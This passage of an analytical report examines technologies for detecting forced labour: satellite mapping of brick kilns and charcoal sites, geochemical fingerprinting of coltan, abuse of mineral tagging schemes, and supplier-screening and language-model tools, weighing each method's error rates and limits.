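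Inspections could provide the missing negatives as well. Joo and colleagues propose sending inspectors sometimes to the vessels with the highest scores, to find as many offenders as possible, and sometimes to vessels chosen at random, to learn how the model performs across the fleet. Random inspections would find fewer offenders at first, but if they included crew interviews, they could reveal how many unflagged vessels use forced labour.

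## Finding brick kilns and mines in satellite images

Software can recognise brick kilns by their shape in satellite images, and unlike a fishing vessel, a kiln won't move before an inspector arrives. Researchers have mapped kilns across South Asia this way, as well as charcoal ovens and gold mines in the Amazon. Their models learn from labelled images of sites, not from cases of forced labour. Labelling an image of a kiln correctly is fairly easy, but assuming that a kiln uses forced labour because abuse is common in the industry is less reliable.

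### How a model finds a kiln

In *Informing action for United Nations SDG target 8.7 and interdependent SDGs*, Boyd, Perrat and colleagues (2021) mapped kilns across 1.55 million square kilometres of Pakistan, northern India, Nepal and Bangladesh. Each pixel in their images covered 50 cm on the ground, fine enough to show a kiln's outline and the long shadow of its chimney.

1. They trained a detector, a neural network that draws a box around each object it recognises and gives the box a score. The first training set was 1,000 kilns that online volunteers had marked in a small part of Rajasthan.
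2. They ran this detector over the whole region and picked 3,000 of the detections at random. An expert searched the area around each one for false and missed kilns, which produced 2,709 examples from many kinds of landscape.
3. They retrained the detector on 2,209 of these and used the other 500 to decide when to stop training.
4. They cut the images into tiles of one square kilometre. The tiles overlapped, so that at least one would show each kiln whole.
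5. They ran the detector on every tile, merged duplicate boxes and stored the locations as a map.

The map shows 66,455 kilns. An expert who compared it with the images found a precision of 98% and a recall of 87%. If those rates hold across the region, about 1,300 of the mapped sites are not kilns, and the true total is about 75,000.

A kiln detector needs very high precision because almost every image tile it scans is empty. *Tiny-Inception-ResNet-v2* (Nazir, Khurshid and colleagues, 2019) reported 98.5% precision and 90.5% recall on about 700 test images. The researchers then applied their model to a region of some 50 million tiles. If it wrongly flagged one empty tile in a thousand, the map would show about 50,000 kilns that do not exist. Raising the confidence threshold removes many such errors but usually lowers recall. The researchers used a threshold of 0.5 for an example map in Pakistan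 and 0.9 for one in India.

### How much detail an image needs

The European Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images with pixels 10 m wide, in which a typical kiln covers about 30 pixels. The table shows how many pixels a kiln would cover in sharper images, based on that figure. It also includes a charcoal oven 3 m across, the usual size in the Brazilian Amazon, and a hypothetical mining pit 5 m across.

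| Pixel width | Brick kiln | Small pit | Charcoal oven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 12,000 pixels | 80 pixels | 28 pixels |
| 4.77 m | 130 pixels | 0.9 pixels | 0.3 pixels |
| 10 m | 30 pixels | 0.2 pixels | 0.07 pixels |

Free images are good enough to find kilns and large areas that miners have dug up, but not a single small pit. Charcoal ovens usually stand in long rows, so software can recognise the row even where one oven would be a blur. Some projects save money by combining free and high-resolution images. In *Brick Kiln Dataset for Pakistan’s IGP Region Using AI*, for example, Hamdani, Zakir and colleagues (2024) searched Sentinel-2 images first and then used high-resolution ones.

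Small-scale mines, often called artisanal mines, are harder to outline than kilns because they have no standard shape. A segmentation network suits them better than a detector because it classifies every pixel as mine or not mine instead of drawing a box. Recent datasets for this work include *LAMES* (2026), which covers both large and artisanal mines, and *ELDOR* (2026), which covers illegal gold mining in the Amazon. Illegal mining does not imply forced labour, since a man who digs for gold without a licence may be working for himself. Forced labour can also occur at a licensed mine, which may hold its workers through debt. Satellite images can't show whether a mine is licensed or whether its workers are in debt.

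### Three approaches compared

*Detecting Brick Kiln Infrastructure at Scale* (Nazir, Chen and colleagues, February 2026) compares several ways of finding kilns around five cities. The researchers collected over 1.3 million image tiles with pixels about 15 cm wide on the ground.

Two of the methods use foundation models, which other developers have trained on general data. RemoteCLIP scores how well a tile matches two written descriptions, one of a kiln and one of crop fields. The researchers used 350 tiles per city to work out how to turn these scores into a yes-or-no answer, and another 150 to test the method. Rex-Omni draws boxes around objects described in written prompts. The researchers gave it eight prompts and kept a box only if at least five of the prompts produced overlapping boxes.

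The remote-sensing method needs no training. It looks for the red of fired brick:

redness = (red − larger of green and blue) ÷ (red + larger of green and blue)

The program scores each pixel by subtracting its green value from its red value and dividing by their sum. A brick-coloured pixel with red 120 and green 80 scores 40 ÷ 200 = 0.2, while a leafy one with red 60 and green 90 scores −0.2. Because kilns operate for only part of the year, the program takes a high score from each pixel's yearly range. It then discards areas where more than a tenth of the buildings are over 3 m tall, since red city buildings look much like kilns.

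| City | Tiles | RemoteCLIP, F1 | Redness method, F1 | Rex-Omni, tiles with a box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lahore | 450,045 | 0.526 | 0.533 | 25% |
| Delhi | 520,800 | 0.465 | 0.305 | 20% |
| Kathmandu | 51,480 | 0.446 | 0.166 | 18% |
| Gazipur | 132,384 | 0.491 | 0.650 | 25% |
| Kabul | 159,870 | 0.471 | 0.436 | 15% |

The paper lists the Rex-Omni results as F1 scores, but they are only the share of tiles in which the model drew an accepted box, whether or not there was a kiln inside. Rex-Omni takes 8.2 seconds per tile, so processing the whole collection would take about four months on one data-centre processor, compared with about eight days for the redness method on a laptop.

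RemoteCLIP's scores are poor as well. They average the F1 for kilns and the F1 for everything else, so if one tile in ten showed a kiln, a program that always answered "no kiln" would score 0.47. The redness method did well in Gazipur, where kilns stand apart from other buildings, and badly in Kathmandu, where some are surrounded by the city. The tiles may be part of the problem. Each is only 38 m wide, smaller than a kiln, and they do not overlap, so a tile may show a patch of brick without the chimney.

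The fourth method, ClimateGraph, is a graph neural network. It starts from a list of places, describes each by its land cover, climate and colours in satellite images, and links it to its eight nearest neighbours, taking account of the compass direction of each link. ClimateGraph scored 0.79, against 0.78 for the best existing graph network and 0.62 for two others. Nazir and colleagues call it the strongest model overall, but the image models were tested differently. ClimateGraph only sorts places that are already on a list, so it could not find an unrecorded kiln on its own.

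Five years earlier, Boyd's team had achieved precision and recall that give an F1 of about 0.92. The tests differ, but the gap suggests that a couple of thousand carefully checked local examples help more than a newer general-purpose model.

### The largest hand-checked census

*SentinelKilnDB* (2025), from the Indian research group Sustainability Lab, contains 62,671 kilns: 42,982 in nine Indian states, 12,177 in Pakistan, 6,903 in Bangladesh and 609 in Afghanistan. The researchers first trained a detector on 30,638 kilns from an earlier project, ran it over new areas and checked every prediction by eye in sharper images. They then repeated the cycle four times. The checking took 208 hours, or about 12 seconds for each kiln they kept.

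Checking the detector's predictions removes false kilns but cannot reveal the ones it missed. As evidence that the census is complete, Sustainability Lab compared its district totals in the state of Uttar Pradesh with an official survey of 19,671 kilns and found a correlation of 0.94. This shows that the map has more kilns where the survey has more, but the correlation would be just as high if the map missed a third of the kilns in every district. Comparing the totals directly would be better evidence of completeness.

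Sustainability Lab's *Benchmark Results* shows how much detectors depend on the landscape they were trained on. Scores run from 0 to 100 and combine precision and recall over many thresholds, counting a box as correct if it overlaps the true one by at least half. RT-DETR, one of the best detectors, scored 84.7 in Uttar Pradesh, 75.6 in Punjab and 61.5 in Dhaka. When it was trained on images of India, Bangladesh and Pakistan and tested on Afghanistan, it scored 49.9. A detector that works well in one country therefore needs testing again before anyone relies on it in another.

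### From kilns to workers

Boyd and colleagues write that they "do not measure slavery per se" but map places where it is likely. Other researchers are less careful. In a 2026 comparison, Nazir puts nearly 29.3 million people in forced labour in the South Asian brick belt, more than the ILO's estimate of 27.6 million for the whole world.

Forced labour in kilns usually involves debt, starting with an advance that a labour contractor pays workers before the season. Anti-Slavery International (2017) found that 96% of the men it interviewed at Indian kilns had taken an advance. Taking one does not prove coercion, since some workers can repay it and leave. Researchers have to ask workers whether they can do so.

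| Survey | Kilns | Workers in forced labour or trafficked |
|---|---|---|
| Nepal, 2019 | 301 | 3.5% |
| Khulna Division, Bangladesh, 2023 | 246 | about 20% |
| Sindh, Pakistan, 2023, workers sampled at kilns | 80 | 16.5% |
| Sindh, Pakistan, 2023, workers referred by other workers | – | 33.6% |

The Nepalese figure comes from ILO, UNICEF and CBS's *Report On Employment Relationship Survey in The Brick Industry in Nepal* (2020), which applied the ILO's two conditions for forced labour. The other surveys used a US State Department list of indicators, certain combinations of which count as trafficking or forced labour. Some of the gap between countries may therefore come from the different definitions.

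For *Productivity Gains and Work Conditions in Coercive Labor Markets* (2024), Miller, Biswas and colleagues interviewed six people in private at each brick kiln they studied in Bangladesh. At half of the kilns, at least one interviewee's situation met the definition of trafficking. Workers at more than 70% of kilns reported child labour, mostly by children aged 14 to 17. These are the closest available figures for the share of sites with abuses, but they may not apply to kilns on a satellite map because the kilns studied were all of one type and came from lists kept by owners' associations.

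On average, 1.1 of the six people interviewed at each kiln met the definition of trafficking. If trafficked workers were spread evenly, about 70% of kilns would have had at least one among the six, but only 50% did. Trafficking therefore appears to be concentrated at some kilns. A map that marks every kiln the same way doesn't show which ones, and that is what an inspector most needs to know. However, finding no trafficked workers in six interviews doesn't show that a kiln has none. If a tenth of its workers were trafficked, six picked at random would include none of them more than half the time.

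The two results from Sindh show how much the method of finding workers can matter. The same team interviewed 800 people with each method. *Estimating Prevalence of Forced Labor in the Brick Kiln Industry in Pakistan* (2025) gives a 95% confidence interval of 12.1% to 22.2% for the kiln sample and 29.0% to 38.7% for the referral sample, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Johns Hopkins Bloomberg School of Public Health's *Results from the Field* (2024) suggests that the interview location may be a key factor. Workers may say less at the kiln, which would be a problem for inspectors too.

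In *Brick by brick*, Colabuono-McDonagh (2025) tried to connect a kiln map directly to known cases of forced labour or trafficking. The study used satellite data to check whether 5,835 kilns in the Indian states of Punjab and Haryana met five environmental rules, to test the idea that kilns which broke these rules might also be more likely to exploit workers. About a fifth passed all five. There were too few good records of freed workers to test this, and some of the kilns that passed had used forced or trafficked labour.

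A more direct test would be for researchers to pick kilns at random from a satellite map and interview their workers away from the kilns. They could then estimate the share of mapped kilns with abuses and check whether those kilns look different from the others in satellite images.

### Sending inspectors to charcoal sites in Brazil

Brazilian labour prosecutors already use a satellite map to choose sites to inspect. Workers in the Amazon burn felled trees in rows of ovens to make charcoal for the steel industry, often at remote camps that soon move. Prosecutors used to rely on tips, many anonymous, and could spend days looking for a camp.

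A team at Stanford University collected inspection reports from 2018 to 2020, obtained satellite images of about 200 of the sites from the time of the inspections, and labelled their visible features by hand, according to Stanford HAI's *Detecting Modern-Day Slavery From the Sky* (2022). The resulting tool searches new images for similar sites. It prioritises those with the highest risk and the densest clusters of activity, according to Stanford Human Trafficking Data Lab's *Using AI to Detect Human Trafficking from Space in the Brazilian Amazon*. In an early trial, it picked out 21 likely sites, which officials investigated further before sending a task force.

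Stanford University's *Satellite data reveals hidden labor trafficking in Brazil* (2026) reports that the tool helped to uncover nearly 200 unknown sites, and that prosecutors inspected 130 of them. The number of raids rose tenfold, and the number of workers rescued rose more than tenfold. This is the best evidence that a satellite map can help people in forced labour. Since raids and rescues rose by similar factors, rescues per raid probably changed little. The tool may have helped mainly by making many more raids possible, at sites about as likely to involve abuse as those prosecutors used to find through tips.

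The published results do not give the share of the 130 sites where inspectors found abuses, so nobody can calculate the map's precision as a guide to forced labour. The term "rescued" does not always imply coercion, because Brazilian law also counts degrading conditions and exhausting hours as slave labour. Stanford FSI's *Stanford Researchers Investigate Human Trafficking Alongside Brazilian Partners* describes a man who tended ovens for 16 to 18 hours a day. He would not say whether he was there against his will, and did not commit to leaving with the officers.

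The team also expects traffickers to adapt. If they spread out their ovens or hide them under trees, the map will increasingly show only the operators who do not hide theirs, including lawful ones.

An inspector who finds a site lawful can leave, but a bank or steel company that used the map as a blacklist would punish the owner without a visit. A boycott of every mapped kiln would also harm workers. In Nepal, a survey found that 6,229 of the 176,373 manual workers in brick kilns in 2019 were in forced labour. The other 170,000 or so could lose their income, and those in forced labour might still owe their advances.

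## Testing where a mineral came from

Satellite images can show where a mine is, but not where its ore goes, and the ore may pass through several traders before it reaches a smelter. Laboratory tests, tagging schemes and digital records are meant to show which mine a shipment came from. These checks use the mine of origin as a proxy for forced labour, and a flag means that the ore probably came from somewhere other than the declared mine. Most of them were designed to help stop minerals from financing armed groups, not to detect forced labour.

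### From pit to component

Coltan is an ore of tantalum, a metal used in the capacitors of phones, laptops and cars. Global Witness' *Who buys Rwanda's smuggled coltan?* (2026) traces the smuggling route from Rubaya, in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo. Rubaya's mines supply about 15% of the world's tantalum, and the armed group M23, which Rwanda's military backs, had captured them by April 2024.

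1. Traders buy coltan from the mines and pay M23 a tax of $4 per kilo.
2. They smuggle it into Rwanda, mostly through the border city of Goma, and sell it to exporters in Kigali. Smuggled ore often ends up mixed with Rwandan ore.
3. The exporters ship it through ports in Tanzania or Kenya, usually to a trading company.
4. The trading company sells it to a smelter, for example in China or Kazakhstan, which extracts the tantalum.
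5. Component makers turn the tantalum into capacitors for electronics brands.

Cobalt, a battery metal, goes through more chemical processing. Ore and concentrate contain 5% to 15% cobalt, according to IISD's *Commodity profile cobalt* (2026). In one common process, a plant crushes the ore, dissolves it in acid and separates the cobalt from the solution. Batches can lose their identity well before this processing. Re|Source, which sells tracing software, warns in *Cobalt Supply Chain* that mixing and relabelling can happen at several handovers.

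### How a laboratory checks a declared origin

Minerals that crystallised in different places usually contain different traces of other elements. The German geological survey, BGR, has used this since 2006 to develop a test for tin, tantalum and tungsten ores, which it describes in BGR's *Introduction to the Analytical Fingerprint*. The test is meant for shipments whose papers are already in doubt. Martyna, Gäbler and colleagues (2018), in *Geochemical wolframite fingerprinting*, explain a version for wolframite, a tungsten ore:

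1. Researchers collect reference samples from known mines. They had 104 samples from 45 mines, 30 of them in Central Africa. (The abstract gives 64 mines.)
2. The laboratory takes a sample from the doubtful shipment, polishes it and picks out 40 to 50 grains of wolframite under an electron microscope.
3. A laser vaporises a little of each grain, and a mass spectrometer measures 46 elements. The reference collection contains 5,327 grains.
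4. A program compares the shipment with a sample from the declared mine and, in turn, with each sample from another mine. Each time, it first finds the combination of elements that best separates the two mines.
5. It measures how far apart the samples are. If 70% of the shipment's grains fall below some value but only 40% of the declared mine's grains do, and the gap is no larger at any other value, the distance is 0.30.
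6. It checks whether the results look more like those for two samples from the same mine or for two samples from different mines.

The last step produces a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = probability density of the result if the mines are the same ÷ probability density if they differ

A likelihood ratio above 1 supports the declared origin, and one below 1 counts against it. The probability that the declaration is true also depends on the odds before the test, which an investigator has to multiply by the ratio to get the odds after it. If the declaration seemed as likely to be true as false, a ratio of 10 raises its probability to 91%. If the odds were ten to one against it, the same ratio raises its probability only to 50%.

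### How often the laboratory is wrong

In tests on the reference collection, error rates were usually no higher than about 15%, both for samples from the same mine and for samples from different mines. At that rate, up to 15 of every 100 honest shipments would fail. (Martyna and colleagues call these failures false negatives, but they count as false positives here because a failed test flags the shipment.) The researchers also compared each of five reliably documented samples from the trading chain with nine reference samples from the same mine. All but a few of the 45 comparisons correctly supported the declared origin.

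Tracing ore to a mine is difficult mainly because grains from the same mine differ so much. Gäbler, Rehder and colleagues (2013), in *Cassiterite fingerprinting by LA-ICP-MS*, measured 8,014 grains of tin ore from 185 concentrates. Within a single concentrate, the amount of an element typically varied by a factor of ten to a hundred. Uranium helped to distinguish two Rwandan deposits, Nemba and Nyagasagara, but gallium did not. Only 13 locations had more than one independent sample, so there was little data on how much a mine's ore normally varies.

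The result also depends on how much difference between samples the test allows. Gäbler, Schink and Gawronski (2020), in *Data Evaluation for Cassiterite and Coltan Fingerprinting*, compared seven tin samples from one deposit with each other. They set the limit at the average plus either two or three standard deviations. The three-deviation limit accepted every comparison, while the two-deviation limit wrongly rejected three of the six comparisons for one sample. A looser limit rejects fewer true declarations but accepts more false ones.

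BGR says the test can reliably distinguish coltan from dig sites a few hundred metres apart. Dating the ore is much less precise. It places African coltan in one of five broad age groups, according to *Fingerprinting of conflict minerals*. Eastern Congo and Rwanda share a geological belt, so age alone is unlikely to distinguish smuggled Congolese coltan from Rwandan coltan.

### Handheld devices

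Laboratory tests are slow, so researchers have also tried portable instruments. Some use X-rays, and others use laser spectroscopy, in which a laser turns a speck of ore into glowing plasma and the colours of the light show which elements it contains. An early laser test correctly identified the origin of over 90% of coltan samples, but the samples came from the United States and Canada (Hark, Harmon and colleagues, 2012, *Application of laser-induced breakdown spectroscopy (LIBS) as a tool*).

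*Geofingerprinting and Provenance Determination of Coltan using Handheld Spectroscopic Devices* (Diwakar, Kessinger and Kellar, 2024) reports accuracy of up to about 98% for machine-learning classifiers trained on readings from both kinds of device, but does not give the number of samples. The collection combined samples from North and South America with concentrates from Congo, so the classifiers may have learned to recognise a continent or a stage of processing. A buyer in Kigali has to tell Rubaya's coltan from coltan mined elsewhere in the region, which is harder.

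In *Geochemical Fingerprinting of Conflict Minerals Using Handheld XRF*, Somarin (2019) used X-rays to analyse 108 ore samples from Congo. Tin and tungsten ores from different areas formed separate groups on his plots, but coltan did so only for some areas. He had just three to six coltan samples per site, so those groups might overlap with more samples.

### What mixing and smelting do to the signal

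Suppose an exporter adds smuggled ore to a bag from the declared mine. For any one element, the distance between the mixed ore and the pure ore is then

distance = share of smuggled grains × distance between the two pure ores

The distance between two ores cannot exceed 1, so a bag with 20% smuggled grains would be at most 0.20 away from the declared mine. In the tin study, samples from the same deposit were about 0.23 apart on average, so a modest amount of smuggled ore could go unnoticed. An analyst might still spot it by examining the grains one by one, since each keeps its own composition, but a sample of 50 grains would contain only about ten smuggled ones.

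Smelting destroys the mineral grains, but some chemical traces can survive, at least for nickel and cobalt. In *Fingerprinting nickel and cobalt supply chain using trace elements*, Shang, Dehaine and colleagues (2025) followed material from a known source through processing. Some ratios, such as nickel to cobalt, stayed stable during nickel extraction, and the sulphur isotopes (sulphur atoms of different mass) survived most stages. But the study covered only one type of deposit, and processors often mix batches from several sources, according to *Increasing Traceability of Responsibly and Sustainably Produced Raw Materials* by GTK, the Finnish geological survey. A test after smelting might show that a blend is unusual, but it would have trouble identifying every mine that contributed to it.

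### Tags, ledgers and impossible output

Tagging is meant to keep each bag of ore identifiable from the start. In Rwanda, officials of the state mining board are supposed to attach a numbered tag to each bag, and buyers can use the number to look up the declared mine. The best-known tagging scheme is ITSCI, which covers tin, tantalum and tungsten ores.

A digital ledger stores entries in a shared database. In a blockchain, each entry includes a code calculated from the one before it, so anyone who changes an old entry also has to change all the later codes. Engineering News' *Glencore, CMOC and ERG to pilot blockchain solution for cobalt tracing* (2021) reports on a blockchain trial by three mining companies. Glencore's chief executive, Ivan Glasenberg, said that traceability was "not enough on its own".

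A blockchain protects an entry from later changes, even if the entry was false from the start. If an official tags a smuggled bag of minerals as the output of a Rwandan mine, the ledger will preserve the false origin. The EU project MaDiTraCe therefore combines digital records with chemical fingerprints and artificial tags (Kloppmann, Moradell Casellas and colleagues, 2026, *Material fingerprinting of critical raw materials as part of an integrated approach*).

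False entries can also show up as impossible quantities:

unexplained share = (tagged weight − estimated output) ÷ tagged weight

If a mine can produce two tonnes in a period but ten tonnes carry its tags, 80% of the tagged tonnage is unexplained. In *ITSCI is unwilling to address its failures* (2022), Global Witness made this comparison by hand for two Congolese areas in early 2021, and concluded that around 80% of the tagged minerals in Nzibira and 90% in Luhago came from illicit sources. ITSCI disputed the scale of the problem in Luhago. Both percentages depend on output estimates from government and industry officials.

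Anomaly-detection software could check every delivery against the mine's capacity, estimated from the number of miners, past output or the growth of the pit in satellite images. No published study appears to have tested machine learning for this purpose. Smugglers could also avoid detection by keeping deliveries within the mine's capacity. If a mine could produce ten tonnes but produces only four, they could add six from elsewhere without raising suspicion.

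### Smuggled coltan with genuine tags

Four traders told Global Witness that they sold Rubaya coltan to exporters in the ITSCI scheme and that it received ITSCI tags. One smuggler said that the exporter in Kigali attached them. Another said he could phone the Rwandan mining authorities, who would bring as many tags as he needed. A third trader received tags in a Congolese border town. When researchers posed as traders from Rubaya, two exporters offered to buy their coltan and help them across the border.

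United Nations experts concluded that Boss Mining, a major Rwandan coltan exporter, bought minerals smuggled from Congo, according to *Major Rwandan coltan exporter bought smuggled Congolese minerals, UN report says*. The company's head denied ever buying coltan from Rubaya, in Congo.

In its reply, ITSCI (2026) says that it issues tags every two weeks, after assessing what each mine could plausibly produce, and that Rwandan officials do not get unlimited supplies. It had suspended four of the exporters that Global Witness named and opened serious incidents against three others. It recorded 184 incidents of tag misuse or implausible output in 2025, 44 of them high-risk, whereas Global Witness counted 70. ITSCI also objects that Global Witness did not link any specific shipment to conflict financing, and says that it does not certify minerals as conflict-free.

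The objection about shipments is partly fair. The traders' accounts are good evidence that laundering happens, but they are not enough to estimate what share of tagged bags contains smuggled ore. ITSCI's incident count does not establish that share either, because a high count could result from careful monitoring, widespread abuse or both.

ITSCI also disputes that its scheme is dominant in Rwanda, because other systems traced most tin and tungsten ore there in 2025. However, ITSCI's own figures show that it traced 2,038 tonnes of coltan, equal to about 62% of the 3,264 tonnes that other countries recorded as imports from Rwanda.

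A chemical test could help settle the dispute, but an expert told Global Witness that Rwanda has repeatedly refused to use the German one and questions its reliability. As a result, the test has never served its intended purpose. Two companies in the coltan trade, Halcyon and SOGECOM, deny buying conflict minerals and cite fingerprinting in their defence. An outsider would need the results, the reference samples and the error rates to assess this defence.

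A routine measurement of tantalum content can also raise suspicion of smuggling. Global Witness saw a sample from Rwanda with a grade above 41%, far higher than is typical for Rwandan coltan. But removing more of the other minerals also raises the grade, so a high grade does not prove smuggling.

### Origin is not a labour condition

Even a perfect origin test would not show how miners were treated, because a mineral's chemistry is the same whether or not the miner was coerced. A source who works in the Rubaya mines told Global Witness that people who defied M23's orders faced beatings and fines, and other evidence showed children working there. Violence and threats are among the ILO's indicators of forced labour, so Rubaya coltan deserves scrutiny.

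Tagging schemes can collect information about labour, but they mostly record problems with tracking the ore. Of the 1,325 incidents that ITSCI reported in 2021, 876 concerned tagging, plausibility and other chain-of-custody issues, and 38 concerned child labour. These figures do not measure how common child labour was, since monitors can report only what they notice.

Proving that cobalt came from Congo would not improve conditions at the mine either. Accidents and child labour are common in small-scale cobalt mining there, according to the Geneva Center for Business and Human Rights. It recommends that companies support formal, regulated small-scale mining, which could improve conditions.

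### When buyers avoid a region

The US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires listed companies to investigate and report on tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold from Congo and its neighbours. The European Union adopted similar duties for importers in 2017. The American rules do not forbid companies to buy conflict minerals, as ITSCI points out, but buying elsewhere is the easiest way for a company worried about its reputation to avoid having anything to report.

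American trade figures are consistent with this. Diwakar and colleagues note that Australia supplied 54% of US tantalum ore imports from 2019 to 2022, although it mines only about 1.5% of the world's total. Congo and Rwanda together supplied 20%. The researchers attribute this pattern to both conflict and poor transport, so the rules may explain only part of it. The figures leave out tantalum that reaches the United States inside finished components.

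Mining may continue after some buyers leave. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *DRC major electronic firms allegedly sourcing conflict coltan* (2026), the smelting company Taniobis says it stopped buying from Congo and Rwanda at the end of 2023, and another, Ulba, says it left the region in May 2024. Yet recorded imports from Rwanda rose from just over 2,900 tonnes in 2024 to 3,264 tonnes in 2025. Other buyers evidently took the ore, and they may check less carefully or pay less.

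Global Witness wants companies to stop buying Rwandan coltan until M23 leaves the Rubaya mines, unless they directly check its origin and grade before export. ITSCI calls this blanket disengagement and argues that it would harm vulnerable communities, but gives no figures. The concern is reasonable, because a boycott would also harm people at Rwandan mines with no connection to M23. But the UN estimates that M23 collects about $800,000 a month from coltan, so continuing to buy it also harms people.

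Researchers cannot tell from trade figures how much income miners have lost since the rules took effect. They would have to survey mining households before and after buyers left, and compare them with households in similar places where buyers stayed. The exception that Global Witness allows would limit the damage if it worked, but it depends on testing ore before anyone mixes it. Without such tests, miners at lawful Rwandan sites have few ways to show that their coltan did not come from Rubaya.

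## Screening suppliers and shipments

A chemical test needs a sample of the ore, but most goods reach a port as finished products in closed containers. Supplier-screening software works from records instead. It maps which companies sell to each other, looks for those with a known connection to forced labour, and flags their customers, even several steps down the chain. The usual proxy for forced labour is a business link to a suspect company or region, and an American law gives this proxy legal force.

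### The Uyghur Act's presumption

The Tariff Act of 1930 bans imports into the United States made with forced labour, and US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) can hold a company's goods if it reasonably suspects forced labour. The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, which took effect in June 2022, requires CBP to presume that forced labour was used for any goods made "wholly or in part" in Xinjiang, the region of north-western China where most Uyghurs live. The same applies to goods from any company on a government blacklist called the Entity List.

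The US Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act creates a rebuttable presumption that goods made wholly or partly in Xinjiang involve forced labour, which means they are treated that way unless the importer proves otherwise. The proof must be "clear and convincing", a high standard that usually requires tracing a product back to its raw materials, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *High-Voltage Enforcement* (2026). The Act sets no minimum share of Xinjiang content, so it covers a shirt sewn in Vietnam if some of its cotton grew in Xinjiang.

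WBAP's *43 Firms Banned From U.S. Imports Starting August 3* (2026) reports that the government added 43 companies to the Entity List in August 2026, bringing it from 144 names to 187. It added three genomics companies in October, according to Newsroom America. Importers therefore need to know whether any of these companies is among their suppliers' suppliers.

### From shipping records to an alert

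1. A screening platform collects customs declarations and shipping documents, which record who sent what to whom. It adds company registers, which list addresses, directors and owners, and blacklists such as the Entity List.
2. It carries out entity resolution, which means deciding which records refer to the same company.
3. It builds a graph in which each company is a point and each line is a sale or a share of ownership. Many countries do not publish customs records, and sales within a country rarely appear in them, so the software infers some of the lines.
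4. It marks suspect companies and passes the risk along the lines to their customers.
5. It sends an alert if a customer's score exceeds a threshold.

Vendors use their own formulas, but a simple version would be

score = confidence in the name match × confidence in each link between the suspect company and the factory

In a hypothetical example, an American brand buys shirts from Lotus Garments in Vietnam. Lotus gets its fabric from Blue River Mills, also in Vietnam, which imports yarn from Jinhe Spinning, a Chinese company. Jinhe is therefore the brand's third-tier supplier. Suppose that the Entity List includes a Jinhe Spinning in Xinjiang.

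The software assigns 90% confidence to the two Jinhes being the same company. It assigns 95% confidence to Jinhe supplying Blue River, because a customs record lists the yarn. No record covers the sale of fabric within Vietnam, but Lotus makes cotton shirts, imports no fabric and is in the same industrial zone as Blue River, so the software infers a link with 80% confidence. The score is 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.68, which is above the threshold of 0.5, so the brand receives an alert about Lotus.

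### How a wrong match or link spreads

"Jinhe" can mean "golden crane" or "golden river", depending on the Chinese characters, but shipping documents often give the name only in Latin letters. If five spinning companies share this spelling and one of them is on the Entity List, the name alone justifies about 20% confidence in a match, not 90%. The score would then be 0.20 × 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.15, too low to trigger an alert. An address or company registration number could show which company it is. The software can also miss a listed company that trades under a new English name.

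One wrong match can affect many businesses. If the innocent Jinhe sells to 20 mills, and each mill supplies ten different factories, the software could wrongly flag 200 factories.

The inferred link can be wrong too. Suppose Jinhe is the listed company, but Lotus buys its fabric from another mill in the same zone. Once an analyst has confirmed the name, the score rises to 1 × 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76, even though Lotus has no connection with Jinhe. And even if every link is real, Blue River may use Jinhe's yarn only for other customers. Ruling this out takes records of individual orders or batches, not just a graph of companies, and many suppliers do not want to share those records.

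False matches add up over a long supply chain. If a factory has ten suppliers, each of those has ten, and each of those has ten more, the trird tier contains 1,000 companies. If screening software wrongly matched one company in 500 to a blacklist, and the errors were independent, there would be an 86% chance of at least one false match in that tier.

### Finding indicators in news reports

A blacklist contains only companies that a government has already investigated, so some developers also search news articles for signs of forced labour. If an article says that a factory kept workers' passports, the software should detect the indicator "retention of identity documents" and link it to the right company in the graph. An error in matching names would link the accusation to a different company.

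In 2022, Erick Mendez Guzman and colleagues published RaFoLa, a collection of 989 English-language news articles for training and testing software that detects signs of forced labour. Two annotators looked for the ILO's eleven indicators and marked the passages that supported each one. They found at least one indicator in 43% of the articles. On the 100 articles that both read, their labels agreed with an F1 score of 0.81, so people sometimes disagree even when they follow the same definitions. The labels are proxies for actual forced labour because they record what an article describes, and nobody checked whether the reports were true.

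Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, tested four small language models on the collection's four most common indicators. They gave each model the definition of an indicator and asked whether an article contained evidence of that indicator, without first training the model on labelled examples. The scores below are macro-F1, here the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no".

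| Model | First indicator | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Qwen 3 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Mistral | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.73 |

Each of the four indicators appears in 117 to 256 of the articles, so a program that always gave "no" would score between 0.43 and 0.47. Three of the sixteen results are below that baseline, probably because the models gave "yes" too often. Newer and larger models would probably do better. An average across indicators would be misleading, because the same model can be useful for one indicator and useless for another.

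In *Neurosymbolic Feature Extraction for Identifying Forced Labor in Supply Chains* (July 2025), Wang, Montabon and Rozier proposed combining a language model with formal logic. They first searched two news databases by hand and found over 340 articles describing 125 separate incidents of forced labour. For each incident they recorded 25 features, such as the product, the country and whether the employer provided housing.

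The automated version uses GPT-4 to suggest search terms and then to answer a tree of questions about each article. The first question is whether the article mentions forced labour. If it doesn't, the article gets a relevance score of zero and the program skips the rest. Otherwise, the score is the number of "yes" answers divided by the number of questions, so five out of eight would give 0.625.

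The logical part looks for combinations of features that are common in cases of forced labour and rare elsewhere. One rule flags a product if it crosses a border and either the product or its country of origin is high-risk. A country counts as high-risk if it scores 50 or less out of 100 on a corruption index. Most countries do, so the rule would flag a lot of ordinary trade. It would also miss one of the study's own incidents, in which the accused had forced Mexican and Central American workers to pick onions in the US state of Georgia, because neither onions nor the United States counted as high-risk.

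Wang and colleagues derived this rule from synthetic data. They could not test it on the 125 incidents because they had no cases without forced labour for comparison. They also report no accuracy figures for the language model, so the study does not establish that the method works. One of their earlier ideas, counting how often a company had moved, failed because news articles never mentioned moves.

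*AIMS.au* (2025) provides labelled statements that Australian companies published under the country's Modern Slavery Act between 2019 and 2023. A model trained on them can check whether a company disclosed what the law requires, but a complete statement does not show that the company's suppliers treat workers well.

### What the vendors offer

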